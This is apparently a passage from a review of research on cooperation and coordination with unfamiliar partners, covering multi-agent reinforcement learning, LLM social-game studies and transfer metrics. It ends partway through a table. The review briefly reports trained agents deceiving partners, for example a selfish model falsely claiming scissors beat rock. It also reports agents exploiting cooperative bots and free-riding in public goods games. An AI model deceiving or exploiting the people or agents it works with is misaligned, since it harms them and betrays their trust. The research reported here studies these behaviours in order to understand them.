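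Agapiou and colleagues repeated the comparison with more games, new test partners and revised algorithms. Prosocial agents again did worse on average and better in Clean Up, but they also did best in several other games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt. The Stag Hunt result reversed the earlier finding, so agents trained on a shared reward do not always lose to strangers in that game.

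Some of the prosocial agents' low scores come from sharing the reward, not from being exploited. An agent that shares everyone's reward has trouble learning which of its own actions helped, and it gets rewarded even when the others do all the work. In the chemistry games, prosocial agents did badly even with each other.

The bots generally earned more when their visitors were prosocial, so by this measure prosocial agents were usually the better partners. In Chicken, where both players do worst if neither gives way, prosocial visitors greatly increased the bots' earnings but made those earnings slightly less equal, probably because not every bot found a visitor to exploit. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the bots' earnings may indicate how an agent would affect people, so they are at least as relevant as the main score when evaluating an agent meant to work with humans.

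### Partners who answer in kind

Several of Agapiou and colleagues' bots are conditional cooperators, or reciprocators. In their game Coins, two players collect coins, and each coin is equally likely to be either player's colour. Collecting any coin earns 1 point, but if it is the other player's colour, that player loses 2 points. A harsh reciprocator takes only its own colour until the agent takes one of its coins, and then takes every coin it can for 100 steps. A generous one does this only after the agent takes three of its coins within 150 steps.

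Suppose 20 coins appear every 100 steps and the players are equally quick. An agent that takes one of the harsh reciprocator's coins earns 1 point but then misses out on the 10 points it would have earned from 100 steps of mutual cooperation, because two players who take everything average zero.

The table shows what three simple agents would earn from 100 coins with different bots, under the same assumptions.

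| Agent | Bot that always cooperates | Bot that always defects | Harsh reciprocator | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 50 | −25 | 50 | 25 |
| Always defects | 75 | About 0 | About 0 | About 25 |
| Reciprocates | 50 | About 0 | 50 | About 33 |

The first two agents behave in opposite ways but have the same average, so we can't tell from an average over mixed partners whether an agent is cooperative. The reciprocating agent scores higher than both, but an agent that cooperated only with partners who can retaliate would score higher still. It would take every coin from the unconditional cooperator, cooperate with the reciprocator, and average about 42.

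None of the algorithms that Agapiou and colleagues tested learned to cooperate in Coins. The algorithms' normalised scores looked good because the baseline was a random agent, which scores very poorly in this game.

Agents can exploit some reciprocators too. In one Clean Up test, two visitors join five bots that clean only when enough others are cleaning. Once all five have started, they keep each other cleaning, so the visitors can stop. Agents used a similar trick in the 2023 Melting Pot contest, where AIcrowd asked entrants to build agents that balance their own interests with cooperation. In one test, the agents lined up to recognise each other, got a bot to start cleaning, and then left to eat apples.

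An agent that can choose its partners has another defence against defectors. In a rowing game, players pair up for eight races across a river. In one test, only one of five bots rows properly. The agent can find that bot by trying a new partner in each race or by watching the other boats. It then needs to stay with that bot, but it never has to punish anyone.

### The Concordia Contest

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to language models. It reports on a contest at the 2024 NeurIPS machine learning conference, in which 197 people took part and 25 teams submitted a final agent. The agents played text-based games on a platform called Concordia, where each player describes what it wants to do and a program called the Game Master decides what happens.

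Every agent ran on the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The teams did not train it. They designed only the scaffolding, which is the code that stores an agent's memories, does calculations and decides what to ask the model. If $o$ is what an agent observes and $f$ is the scaffolding, the agent's policy is

$$\pi(o) = \text{LLM}(f(o))$$

Only $f$ differed between teams, so the contest compared ways of prompting and organising one model. It did not compare training methods.

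The games came from five environments:

- In Reality Show, contestants talk and then play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt.
- In Pub Coordination, friends with different tastes try to end up in the same pub, which may turn out to be closed.
- In Haggling, merchants bargain over the price of fruit.
- In Labor Collective Action, workers can strike for higher wages, but each is tempted to keep working and let others strike.
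- In State Formation, two villages under threat from raiders negotiate an alliance and have to keep to it.

During two months of development, teams could test their agents in public scenarios once a day. The final evaluation used 14 held-out scenarios in the same five environments, with new partners and changes to the time, place and number of players. Some partners were naive altruists, some were stubborn and some cooperated conditionally. Cooperating was beneficial in most scenarios, but Smith and colleagues included some uncooperative groups to see whether the agents would adapt. As in Melting Pot, the agents were sometimes residents and sometimes visitors.

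The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale where 0 is the lowest possible score in each scenario and 1 is the highest. The average was close to 0.9 in one scenario and much lower in most. Only five agents did clearly better than a standard baseline, the rational agent. Most of the others did about as well as the baseline or significantly worse, so most teams' scaffolding gave no measurable benefit with unfamiliar partners. We can't tell from the contest how the much stronger models now available would do.

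Before the contest, Smith and colleagues labelled each environment with the skills it seemed to require. Agents scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower where they needed to persuade others, negotiate, follow conventions, coordinate or discourage antisocial behaviour. Discouraging antisocial behaviour means recognising uncooperative acts and penalising them appropriately, which is the part of conditional cooperation that an unconditional cooperator lacks. A second analysis estimated each agent's abilities from its pattern of scores. The best agents outperformed the baseline mainly in persuasion, and the worst were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

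These skills are hard to separate with only five environments. All of them except Haggling are labelled as requiring persuasion, so persuasion may seem difficult partly because Haggling, where agents bargain over fruit, is easier. The two environments that test whether agents discourage antisocial behaviour also require persuasion.

Several teams said their agents had scored much higher during development than in the evaluation. Smith and colleagues suggest that the teams may have tuned these agents too closely to the public scenarios. If so, the low scores don't show the best the language model could do. Teams also complained that the organisers had changed the evaluation model partway through, which could also have affected the comparison.

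In the last stage, the five best entries and the baseline played each other. MegaMind, which had placed first in the held-out scenarios, had the lowest Elo rating of the six, although three other ranking methods placed it fourth. The winner had placed fourth in the held-out scenarios. Its scaffolding looked for common ground between the other players while considering its own expected profit, whereas MegaMind chose from a set of "expert" personalities to counter its opponents. One tournament can't show that this difference decided the result, but success with the designers' bots was clearly a poor guide to success with other teams' agents.

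One lower-ranked entry tried to detect copies of itself and cooperate with them. This could help in resident tests, where most players are copies, but it doesn't help the agent cooperate with strangers.

### Recognising a useful partner

Two studies from 2026 test whether an agent can tell when a partner is worth cooperating with. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) introduces PIP, a method for agents that often lose sight of their partner. Like GAMMA, PIP trains an agent to play well with partners from a generative model. It also learns to estimate where a partner that is out of sight is located and what that partner will do next.

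Yang and colleagues tested PIP in a two-player Melting Pot mining game. A player can mine iron alone for 1 point, while each player gets 8 points if both mine the same piece of gold within three steps. The partner was a cooperating, defecting or mixed bot, none of which had appeared in training. Over 100 games with each bot, PIP averaged 213.5 points, compared with 171.3 for GAMMA and 153.1 for GOAT.

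The scores combine all three bots, so they don't show how PIP treated each one. PIP could lead GAMMA by about 42 points just by scoring 127 more with the cooperating bot and the same with the other two. The game also carries little risk for a trusting agent. When a partner is ready to mine gold, joining in earns 8 points and mining iron earns 1, so neither player gains by betraying the other. A bot that won't help with gold wastes the agent's time but can't exploit its trust.

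PIP also did well with people in a cooking game where players saw only the area around them. The 66 participants averaged 476 points with PIP, 370 with GOAT and 356 with GAMMA, and 48 of them preferred PIP. Players in this game share the reward for each dish, so the result is about coordination, not conflicting interests.

*Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas, 2026) studies partners whose goals may differ. In one of its games, two players move around a grid with a goal in each corner and one in the centre. A player scores 1 point for going to a corner they want, but only if the other player goes there too. A player who goes to the centre alone scores 0.2 points. Each player sees a noisy signal of what the other wants.

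The goals worth pursuing are those the agent wants and can actually reach, either alone or with a teammate who shares them:

$$G^* = G_{\text{agent}} \cap \left(G_{\text{teammates}} \cup G_{\text{solo}}\right)$$

An agent can cooperate too much, by waiting in a corner that its teammate doesn't want, or too little, by settling for the centre when its teammate would have joined it in a corner. If the agent wants a corner and expects its teammate to join it there with probability $p$, going there earns $p$ points on average. It should choose the corner if $p$ is above 0.2 and the centre otherwise.

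Taylor-Davies and colleagues' method, GRILL, combines imitation with reinforcement learning. It divides recordings of simple programmed agents pursuing various goals into short stretches with one goal each. A network sorts the stretches by goal, without being told the goals, and learns to copy the actions that go with each. Reinforcement learning then teaches the agent which goal to choose with a given teammate. The idea is that different agents reach the same goal, such as a particular corner, in much the same way, but the best goal to choose depends on the teammate.

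In this game and a fruit-collecting game, GRILL scored higher than three methods that used no recordings. Its choices also depended more on whether its teammate shared its goals. Adding a component that predicts the teammate's actions helped most when the agent had little information about the teammate's goals.

GRILL is the only method in these studies that copies demonstrators, and it copies how they reach a goal, not their decision to cooperate. Its teammates may be unhelpful, but they don't gain by deceiving or exploiting it. Jing and colleagues trained agents to imitate recorded play and tested them with unfamiliar partners, but in a game where everyone shares the score. The failures of prosocial agents in Melting Pot are therefore not evidence that imitation fails, and the Concordia results don't show what training on cooperative examples would do for a language model.

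Melting Pot's bots would make a direct test possible. Researchers could record agents that cooperate with reciprocators but avoid being exploited by defectors, train clones on the recordings, and place each clone as a visitor among unfamiliar bots. For comparison, they could train other clones on recordings in which every player cooperates, where tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation look the same. If the first group did better with defectors and just as well with reciprocators, the demonstrators' responses to defectors would have carried over to unfamiliar partners.

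## Language models trained on cooperative examples

A language model learns from a huge amount of text about people cooperating, bargaining and cheating each other before anyone trains it on chosen demonstrations. This gives it an advantage over an agent trained to play a kitchen game, because it already shares a language and many customs with its future partners. It also makes the effect of the demonstrations harder to measure, since the model might have cooperated without them. The Concordia Contest couldn't measure it because every entry ran on the same model. A better test is to train a model further on cooperative examples and compare it with the original.

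### Copying a stronger model's conversations

*SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on conversations between two copies of the much stronger GPT-4. The conversations took place in SOTOPIA, an environment where two models play characters with private goals. In one task, Sam wants to persuade Mia to join a trip she has already declined.

GPT-4 wrote the training tasks, which involved negotiation, collaboration and competition. It also rated how well each character achieved its goal, from 0 to 10. Mistral-7B first learned to copy GPT-4's highly rated conversations. It then talked with copies of itself and learned from its own highly rated conversations, a step that Wang and colleagues call self-reinforcement.

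In the test, the trained Mistral-7B played 90 new tasks with GPT-3.5, which had taken no part in the training conversations. GPT-4 rated Mistral-7B's goal completion at 5.07 before training, 7.27 after cloning, and 7.62 after cloning and self-reinforcement, which matched GPT-4's own score. Self-reinforcement alone raised the score to only 5.83, so the demonstrations produced most of the gain.

Human raters scored the fully trained model lower than GPT-4 did. On the 14 hardest tasks, GPT-4 gave the model 5.71 and itself 5.89, while people gave them 4.29 and 5.25. GPT-4 had also chosen the training conversations, so the model had probably learned some things that GPT-4 rates highly and people don't. People still rated the trained model well above the original on believability, following social rules and maintaining the relationship with the other character.

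These demonstrators were socially successful, but not always cooperative. A character who bargains hard can get a high goal rating while leaving the other character worse off, and the clone would learn to do the same.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SOTOPIA-Ω*, usefully compare performance with unfamiliar partners and with copies of the same model. The table shows automatic goal ratings on the hard tasks. The last row shows their own version of Mistral-7B, trained on different demonstrations.

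| Model | With GPT-3.5 | With a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B before training | 3.84 | 3.41 |
| SOTOPIA-π model | 5.34 | 7.07 |
| GPT-4 | 5.92 | 6.66 |
| SOTOPIA-Ω model | 6.31 | 7.28 |

The SOTOPIA-π model scored higher than GPT-4 when each was paired with a copy of itself, but lower when each was paired with GPT-3.5. The SOTOPIA-π model scored 1.73 points lower with GPT-3.5 than with a copy, while GPT-4 scored only 0.74 lower. Some drop is unsurprising because GPT-3.5 is a weaker partner, but the SOTOPIA-π model's drop was larger, so some of what it learned seems to work best with a partner that learned the same things. The automatic rater also tends to overrate trained models, which may explain part of the difference.

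The last row suggests that better demonstrations help with an unfamiliar partner. Zhang and colleagues noticed that pairs of GPT-4 agents often stopped making progress after a few turns because each held to its position, and that a clone inherits this habit. They had another model, Qwen2.5-72B, produce new conversations. When the characters' goals clashed, a program guided both sides through a negotiation in which each stated what it valued, guessed what the other valued, and made and revised proposals. A clone trained on these conversations outscored the SOTOPIA-π model by almost a point when partnered with GPT-3.5. The negotiation steps may not explain the whole gain, because the demonstrator was also a different model.

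### Rewarding individual remarks

In *SOTOPIA-RL*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) first trained another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to copy conversations between GPT-4o agents, then improved it by reinforcement learning with a reward for each remark.

To set the rewards, GPT-4o read each finished conversation and estimated how much every remark had contributed to the result. If $G$ is the rating of the whole conversation and $c_t$, between 0 and 1, is the credit for remark $t$, the reward is

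$$r_t = G\, c_t$$

Yu and colleagues calculated a remark's reward by multiplying its credit by the conversation's rating, so a remark with a credit of 0.5 in a conversation rated 8 earns 4 points. They did this separately for achieving the goal, maintaining the relationship and gaining knowledge, then put the three rewards on a common scale and averaged them. They trained a second model to predict a remark's average reward from the conversation up to that point, so that it could score new remarks during training.

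The trained model outscored the model trained only to imitate when the rater saw the whole conversation, by 7.81 to 6.76 on the hard tasks. When the rater saw only what came before each remark, the trained model scored 6.69, slightly below the imitator. The value of a question or an offer depends on how the partner responds, which a model can't learn by imitating the remark alone.

Those scores came from tests in which the partner was the clone, the model that reinforcement learning had started from. With GPT-4o as the partner, the trained model scored 7.17, compared with 6.97 for GPT-4o in the same role. GPT-4o was not entirely new either, because it had produced the demonstrations. But Yu and colleagues found an improvement with each of the five partner models they tried, so the model had not just learned to handle one partner.

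The gain was again smaller in human ratings than in automatic ones. The new model scored 0.97 points higher than a model trained by the SOTOPIA-π method when rated automatically, but 0.48 points higher when rated by people. Rewarding relationships and knowledge as well as the goal raised the automatic rating by 0.60 points but the human rating by only 0.09. No people took part in these conversations, so the ratings are only indirect evidence of how the model would get on with a human partner.

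### Training on reasoning about the future

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in four repeated games in which betrayal pays, at least in the short run. Each model played copies of itself for up to 500 rounds. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined as the models saw more of the game's history. The models that kept cooperating wrote more about the future in their reasoning.

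To test whether this reasoning mattered, Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on 1,751 examples of it. The examples came from six models playing a public goods game, in which three players decide whether to contribute to a common fund. Liu and colleagues selected the examples for long-term reasoning, regardless of the final choice, but 98% ended in cooperation, so the model learned almost entirely from cooperative demonstrators.

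When the players could see the last 80 rounds, training raised cooperation in the public goods game from 50.3% to 99.9%. It also raised cooperation in three games that were not in the training data: from 85.3% to 100% in the Prisoner's Dilemma, from 34.8% to 100% in a trust game, and from 16.6% to 95.9% in the Traveler's Dilemma, where each player is tempted to claim slightly less money than the other.

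These games use different names for the cooperative choice, so the model had not just memorised an answer. Liu and colleagues conclude that it had learned to reason in a forward-looking way that carries over between games. But it may instead have learned a simpler rule, to choose whatever is best for the group, which would carry over just as well.

Separating these explanations would require a different partner, and Liu and colleagues report no test of the trained model with a defector or with any other model. Games between copies that almost always cooperate can't show whether the cooperation is conditional. One hint comes from the Traveler's Dilemma, where the copies ended up competing to make the lowest claim in between 12% and 25% of runs at three of the history lengths. The trained model therefore didn't cooperate unconditionally in that game, but this doesn't show that it would defend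 itself sensibly against a stranger.

The training may have made the model too forgiving. Several of the seven models often defected in the public goods game, so some of the selected reasoning probably recommended cooperation after a defection. Such forgiveness could end a cycle of retaliation, but it could also encourage a partner who intends to keep defecting.

Liu and colleagues paired unequal players only when testing models that had not been trained on cooperative examples. In the trust game, a copy of Llama 4 Scout that saw two rounds of history played against a copy that saw 80. The first cooperated 32% of the time and the second 4%, so a difference in memory was enough to leave the more trusting player with most of the losses.

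Cooperative examples can also change a model's behaviour without training. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in 6.9% of rounds in the trust game when it was given records of 80 real rounds. When Liu and colleagues replaced all but the latest two records with invented ones showing mutual cooperation, it cooperated in 97.4%. This sensitivity to the record helps a model cooperate with a good partner and stop cooperating with a bad one. Training a model to cooperate regardless of the record would remove this protection against bad partners.

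### Learning to cooperate selectively

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested trained models with selfish partners in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. None of the models was trained to imitate demonstrators, but some had practised only with cooperative copies of themselves, so their results show what can go wrong when a model has experienced only cooperation.

In one of the games, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins each round. Each player has a hidden rock-paper-scissors hand. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values each at 1. The players exchange messages, and then each claims a number of coins. If the claims total more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to the claims.

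The players do best jointly when they reveal their hands honestly and give all the coins to the player who values them more. That player gets 100 points and the other gets none, so each averages 50 over many rounds. If both always claim all the coins, each gets five per round and averages 27.5 points.

Piche and colleagues trained three kinds of player from Qwen2.5-7B. Selfish players learned to maximise their own reward, and summed-reward players learned to maximise both players' total. The third kind learned by Advantage Alignment, which makes the weight an agent gives its partner's reward depend on how well the agent has been doing. The table gives the average points per round for the player in the left-hand column.

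| Player | With a summed-reward partner | With a selfish partner | With an Advantage Alignment partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | 49.9 | 17.5 | 37.1 |
| Selfish | 50.6 | 27.5 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | 44.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 |

The summed-reward players cooperated almost perfectly with their copies, but a selfish partner cut their score by about two thirds. The selfish partner averaged 50.6 points, barely more than the 50 or so it would have earned by cooperating honestly. A simple cooperator that claimed every coin when it held the winning hand, and none otherwise, would have averaged 25 points with such a partner. The trained cooperators averaged only 17.5, so they must have given up some coins that were worth more to them than to their partner.

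Advantage Alignment players were far better protected against selfish partners, averaging 26.2 points with them, close to the 27.5 that two selfish players earn together. Their partners also had a reason to cooperate, since a selfish player earned 30.0 points when paired with them and a summed-reward player earned 37.1.

The method works by changing which actions training reinforces. An action's advantage is how much better the player's later rewards turn out than expected. Let $A_t$ be the player's own advantage in round $t$ and $B_t$ the partner's. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if $A_t$ is positive. Advantage Alignment instead uses

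$$A_t + \beta\gamma\left(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A_k\right)B_t$$

The sum in brackets measures how well the player has done so far, with $\gamma$ discounting distant rounds so that recent ones count more. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the added term.

Suppose cooperating takes 1 point from the player and gives the partner 3, and that $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 1. If the player's past advantages add up to 2, cooperating scores $-1 + 2\times 3 = 5$, and training makes it more likely. If the partner has been defecting and the player's past advantages add up to −2, cooperating scores $-1 - 2\times 3 = -7$, and training makes it less likely. The model gradually learns to help partners who have treated it well and to withhold help from the rest. Once trained, it doesn't need access to the partner's rewards, because it can respond to the partner's visible behaviour.

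Piche and colleagues then trained new selfish models against fixed opponents. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model, the learner found ways to exploit its opponent, such as claiming that scissors beat rock. Against an Advantage Alignment player, the learner learned to cooperate, because no other strategy gave it a higher reward.

The method is not yet reliable. Two of eight training runs produced greedy players. The spread of scores in Trust-and-Split is consistent with two greedy runs and six that averaged about 46 points with copies of themselves. Three runs with another base model, Olmo 3, broke down completely. Even the successful players took advantage of unconditional cooperators, who earned 37.1 points with them and 49.9 with each other. Piche and colleagues did not pair Advantage Alignment players from different runs, so those players might have learned incompatible conventions.

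### What released models do

Most people who use language models as agents rely on models that companies have already trained, and outsiders can't vary the training methods. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 of these models in 38 games. Across the cooperation games, the share of cooperative choices ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Success in games that mainly require coordination varied much less.

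An overall rate can't show whether a model cooperates selectively, so Affonso also measured how each model responded to its partner's last move.

| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The most cooperative models were therefore conditional cooperators. Their partners included scripted players that retaliated, chose at random or always defected, so these games are better evidence of selective cooperation than games between copies of the same model.

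Models with similar cooperation rates could still behave differently in the last of ten rounds, when retaliation was no longer possible. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in that round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games through the ninth round but never in the tenth, a change that a partner could not have predicted from the earlier rounds alone.

It is unclear whether the companies' use of cooperative training examples caused these differences. Affonso observed only finished models, which differ in their initial training text, size, later training data and rewards all at once, and acknowledges that such data can't identify the cause. Affonso did find that the developer predicted cooperation better than a model's size or reasoning ability did, and suggests that Anthropic's method of training on written principles gives its models more consistent habits.

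Differences between models from the same company make the explanation even harder. OpenAI's cooperation rate fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, but was 48.4% in GPT-5.4. Google's rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash. A company could have used many cooperative examples and then weakened their effect with later training. Piche and colleagues found a similar effect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Every model they tested started out more cooperative than a selfish player, but lost that tendency when they trained it to maximize its own reward.

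The models also faced different partners. Affonso tested nine leading models only against scripted strategies, with one trial for each combination of game and strategy, while the other 16 models also played each other. How often a conditional cooperator cooperates depends heavily on its partners, so the difference in partners could explain part of the 30-point gap between Anthropic's small Haiku models and its larger ones. It can't explain GPT-5 Nano's low rate, because that model rarely cooperated even after its partner did.

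Cooperation also depends on the rules and the prompt. In *CoopEval* (2026), all the modern models always defected in social dilemmas that had no added rules to support cooperation. Some of these rules restored cooperation even though the models had instructions to pursue selfish goals. Liu and colleagues report that the study also found less cooperation when the other players changed from round to round. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) finds that extra information in the prompt can easily change how models play. A model's cooperation rate in one set of games is therefore a poor guide to how it will treat a new partner elsewhere.

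### Reasoning and free-riding

A model trained to reason at length may find a selfish move that a model that reasons less would miss. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested this in a public goods game with seven copies of one model. Each copy received 20 tokens per round. The game multiplied contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally among the group's members, so when all seven copies were in the same group, each contributed token returned about 0.23 tokens to its contributor. Copies could join a group whose members could reward or punish each other.

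Non-reasoning models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, with Llama 3.3 70B contributing the most. People in an earlier experiment had contributed 18.3. The reasoning models, all from OpenAI, contributed between 5.4 and 12.6. The lowest average came from o1-mini, whose copies contributed five tokens or fewer in 69% of their choices. Its responses often included the argument that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff.

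The reasoning model o3-mini, at its medium setting, was not a free-rider in this sense. It contributed about 11 tokens and never dropped to five or fewer. Two of the five versions had only one run each, and all the models date from early 2025 or earlier. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the reasoning models also differed from the ordinary ones in their training, and two of the four ordinary models came from other developers.

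Liu and colleagues isolate the effect of written reasoning better by testing the same models with and without it. With 80 rounds of history, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in every round of the trust game when it gave only its choice, but in 6.9% of rounds when it had to explain its reasoning first. This was the largest drop they found, but reasoning reduced cooperation in at least one game for each of the seven models. In their training experiment, Mistral-7B cooperated far more after training even though it still reasoned before every choice, which shows that the content of the reasoning matters too.

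Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also found that the models enforced cooperation differently from people. People punished 1.66 times as often as they rewarded, while every model rewarded more often than it punished. Rewards may be enough to sustain cooperation among copies of a cooperative model, but it is unclear whether they would discourage a determined free-rider. No group in this experiment mixed different models.

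### Two different models in one maze

A model can also fail with a partner that wants exactly the same result. Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models on mazes, both alone and paired with a copy of themselves. Half of the models solved the mazes almost perfectly alone with the full map. In pairs, each player saw only part of the map, and nearly all the models did worse than they did alone, even when the solo player got the same two incomplete maps instead of the full one.

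Small distilled models, which had learned from a larger model's output, seemed to lose the most. Distillation is a form of imitation, so copying a strong model's answers may preserve its ability to solve problems better than its ability to work with others. This is weak evidence about cooperative demonstrations, however, because the distilled models were also smaller and nobody had chosen their training data for good teamwork.

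When one model was stronger than the other, the pair's score depended on which model sent the first message. The strong model o3 and the weaker gpt-4.1-mini scored 0.77 when o3 began and 0.62 when gpt-4.1-mini did, on a scale where 1 means reaching the goal. When o3 began, it defined a coordinate system, gave the starting position and requested the missing information. When gpt-4.1-mini began with a vague message, o3 partly copied that style and planned only a step or two ahead.

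Adapting to a partner can mean adopting the partner's bad habits. Davidson and colleagues found that a single opening message from o3 greatly improved a pair of weaker models, even though o3 had seen only its own half of the maze map and couldn't give away the route. o3 helped less the longer the weaker models had talked before it joined. Demonstrations of good openings might therefore be more useful to a model than demonstrations of smooth teamwork after the partners have agreed on how to describe the maze.

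Models could also do worse with a partner from another company. For example, gpt-4.1-mini and gemini-2.5-flash-lite did better with copies of themselves than with each other. Across a larger sample, the odds of a disagreement were 40% lower between copies than between different models. But disagreement was sometimes useful. One of the best partners, grok-3-mini, challenged wrong moves, worked out where the two maps differed and checked this with the other model.

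### Training with varied partners

Several studies from late 2026 change the partners or the training conversations. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) still has one model play every member of a team, but rewards it for sharing useful facts and asking for missing ones. Early in training, the model rarely asks useful questions, so there is little good behaviour to reward, and the researchers add a few demonstrations of requests at moments when asking is the best move. These demonstrations only need to start the habit, which reinforcement learning can then refine.

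*EpiAgent* (2026) uses characters with different bargaining and betting styles in training and tests the resulting models in cross-play. *IB-RL* (2026) trains two models with conflicting goals and examines whether either model's improvement lasts outside the pair. Both methods are meant to avoid the narrow habits that self-play can produce.

Language models can also create varied training partners, as in *PopGen* (2026), where they describe many different ways of playing a game and turn each description into a partner. Agents trained with these partners did better with unfamiliar partners in all four environments than agents trained with ordinary populations, and their worst results improved too. All the test partners were artificial.

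Practice with many partners may still leave an agent slow to react when one partner changes its plan. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, found that language models often carry on with an outdated plan long after a partner has visibly switched to another task. Even a model kept informed of the partner's likely task could recognise the change and still be slow to act on it. Their agent updates its estimate of the partner's task after each of the partner's actions and interrupts its own plan when an action contradicts that estimate.

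## How transfer is measured, and where the measures mislead

An agent may work well with one new partner and badly with the next, so researchers combine many results into a single measure of transfer. Each common measure leaves something out, and two of them can rank the same agents in opposite orders.

### The main measures

The drop from self-play to cross-play is the usual measure when no people take part. If $SP$ is the average self-play score and $XP$ the average cross-play score, then

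$$\text{gap} = SP - XP$$

A large gap is a bad sign, but a small one can simply mean that the agents play badly with everyone. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* reports these scores for Counter Circuit:

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 158 | 32 | 126 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 103 | 107 | −4 |
| MEP | 87 | 83 | 4 |
| State blocking | 246 | 168 | 78 |

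A small gap between self-play and cross-play scores doesn't show that agents coordinate well, since an agent that never moved would have no gap. MEP has almost no gap, but its agents score half as much in cross-play as the agents trained with state blocking.

Cross-play partners usually come from the same training method, so they may share habits that other partners lack. In Hanabi, for example, Hu and colleagues found that a self-play agent did much better with similar agents than with people. The state-blocking study also tested its agents with partners trained by other methods, which is stricter.

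The gap also doesn't show which conventions a pair uses. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, stopped trained Hanabi agents from playing cards in situations where they relied heavily on conventions. Blocking play in one such situation lowered the score only slightly, because the agents partly made up for it in others. Blocking play in several at once lowered the score by 1.84 points, while the separate losses added up to only 0.77. An agent can therefore score almost as well without one convention and still depend on conventions as a whole.

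A second measure is the score with a proxy partner, $J(\pi,h)$, where $\pi$ is the agent and $h$ is usually a clone of human players. It is cheap and repeatable, but a low score may be the proxy's fault. To allow for this, researchers compare the agent with the best response to the same partner. If $BR(p)$ is the best response to partner $p$, then

$$\text{shortfall}(\pi,p) = J(BR(p),p) - J(\pi,p)$$

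*ROTATE* (2025) calls the difference between the best possible score and the agent's score cooperative regret. It measures the whole team's loss, whereas the regret that Tang and colleagues use measures what one player could gain by deviating. Other researchers report the agent's score as a share of the best possible score.

An average score can hide a partner with whom the agent fails completely. The worst-case return, $\min_p J(\pi,p)$, measures only the agent's score with the partner it does worst with. In the invented scores below, Agent A has the better average and Agent B has the better worst case.

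| | Skilled cook, top pot | Skilled cook, bottom pot | Beginner | Mean | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 100 | 90 | 20 | 70 | 20 |
| Agent B | 80 | 70 | 45 | 65 | 45 |
| Best response | 120 | 100 | 50 | 90 | 50 |

The ranking also depends on how we compare the agents with the best response. Agent A has the better worst case in points, since it falls short of the best response by at most 30 points, with the beginner, while Agent B falls short by as many as 40, with the first skilled cook. But Agent B leads by 76% to 71% when we average each agent's share of the best possible score, because this gives the beginner as much weight as the skilled cooks.

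Worst-case return can't distinguish between agents if the test includes a partner who blocks the serving counter all game, because every agent then scores zero with that partner. The shortfall from the best score possible with that partner is also zero, so measuring shortfall doesn't penalise an agent for a hopeless partner. With either measure, the worst case covers only the partners in the test. Villin and colleagues prove a limited guarantee for new partners, which applies to agents trained to maximise their worst-case return. If the hardest new group of partners differs from some training group by less than $\epsilon$, the guaranteed score over $T$ steps falls by at most an amount proportional to $\epsilon T^2$, which can be large in a long game.

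Relative ratings compare agents with each other instead of with a fixed standard. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, agent A's expected share of the points against agent B depends on their ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

An agent rated 200 Elo points above its opponent is expected to win 76% of their contests, counting a draw as half a win. After each contest, the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls, and both change more when the result is unexpected. An agent's rating also depends on who else is in the pool. If A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A, all three can have the same rating even though every contest is predictable. MegaMind's results in the Concordia Contest showed that the choice of ranking method matters too.

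Elo also needs winners and losers, which a common-payoff game doesn't have. Researchers can count an agent as the winner if it scores higher than another agent with the same partner, but this ignores how large the difference is. In mixed-motive games, a high rating may come from exploiting others. The result can also depend on whether the agent's group is the majority or the minority, as in Melting Pot's resident and visitor tests.

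### A smaller gap without coordination training

Gessler and colleagues tested whether the gap in Overcooked comes from clashing conventions or from poor state coverage. They trained ten agents by ordinary self-play and another ten by self-play from varied starting states. To collect these states, they had every agent in the second group play with every other and saved every tenth state. Each agent then trained with a copy of itself, starting every game from a randomly chosen saved state. The researchers repeated this cycle ten times without increasing the total amount of training.

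The agents therefore practised in situations their future partners might create, but never trained with those partners or had a chance to agree on a convention with them.

| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play: own copy / new partner | Gap | Varied starts: own copy / new partner | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
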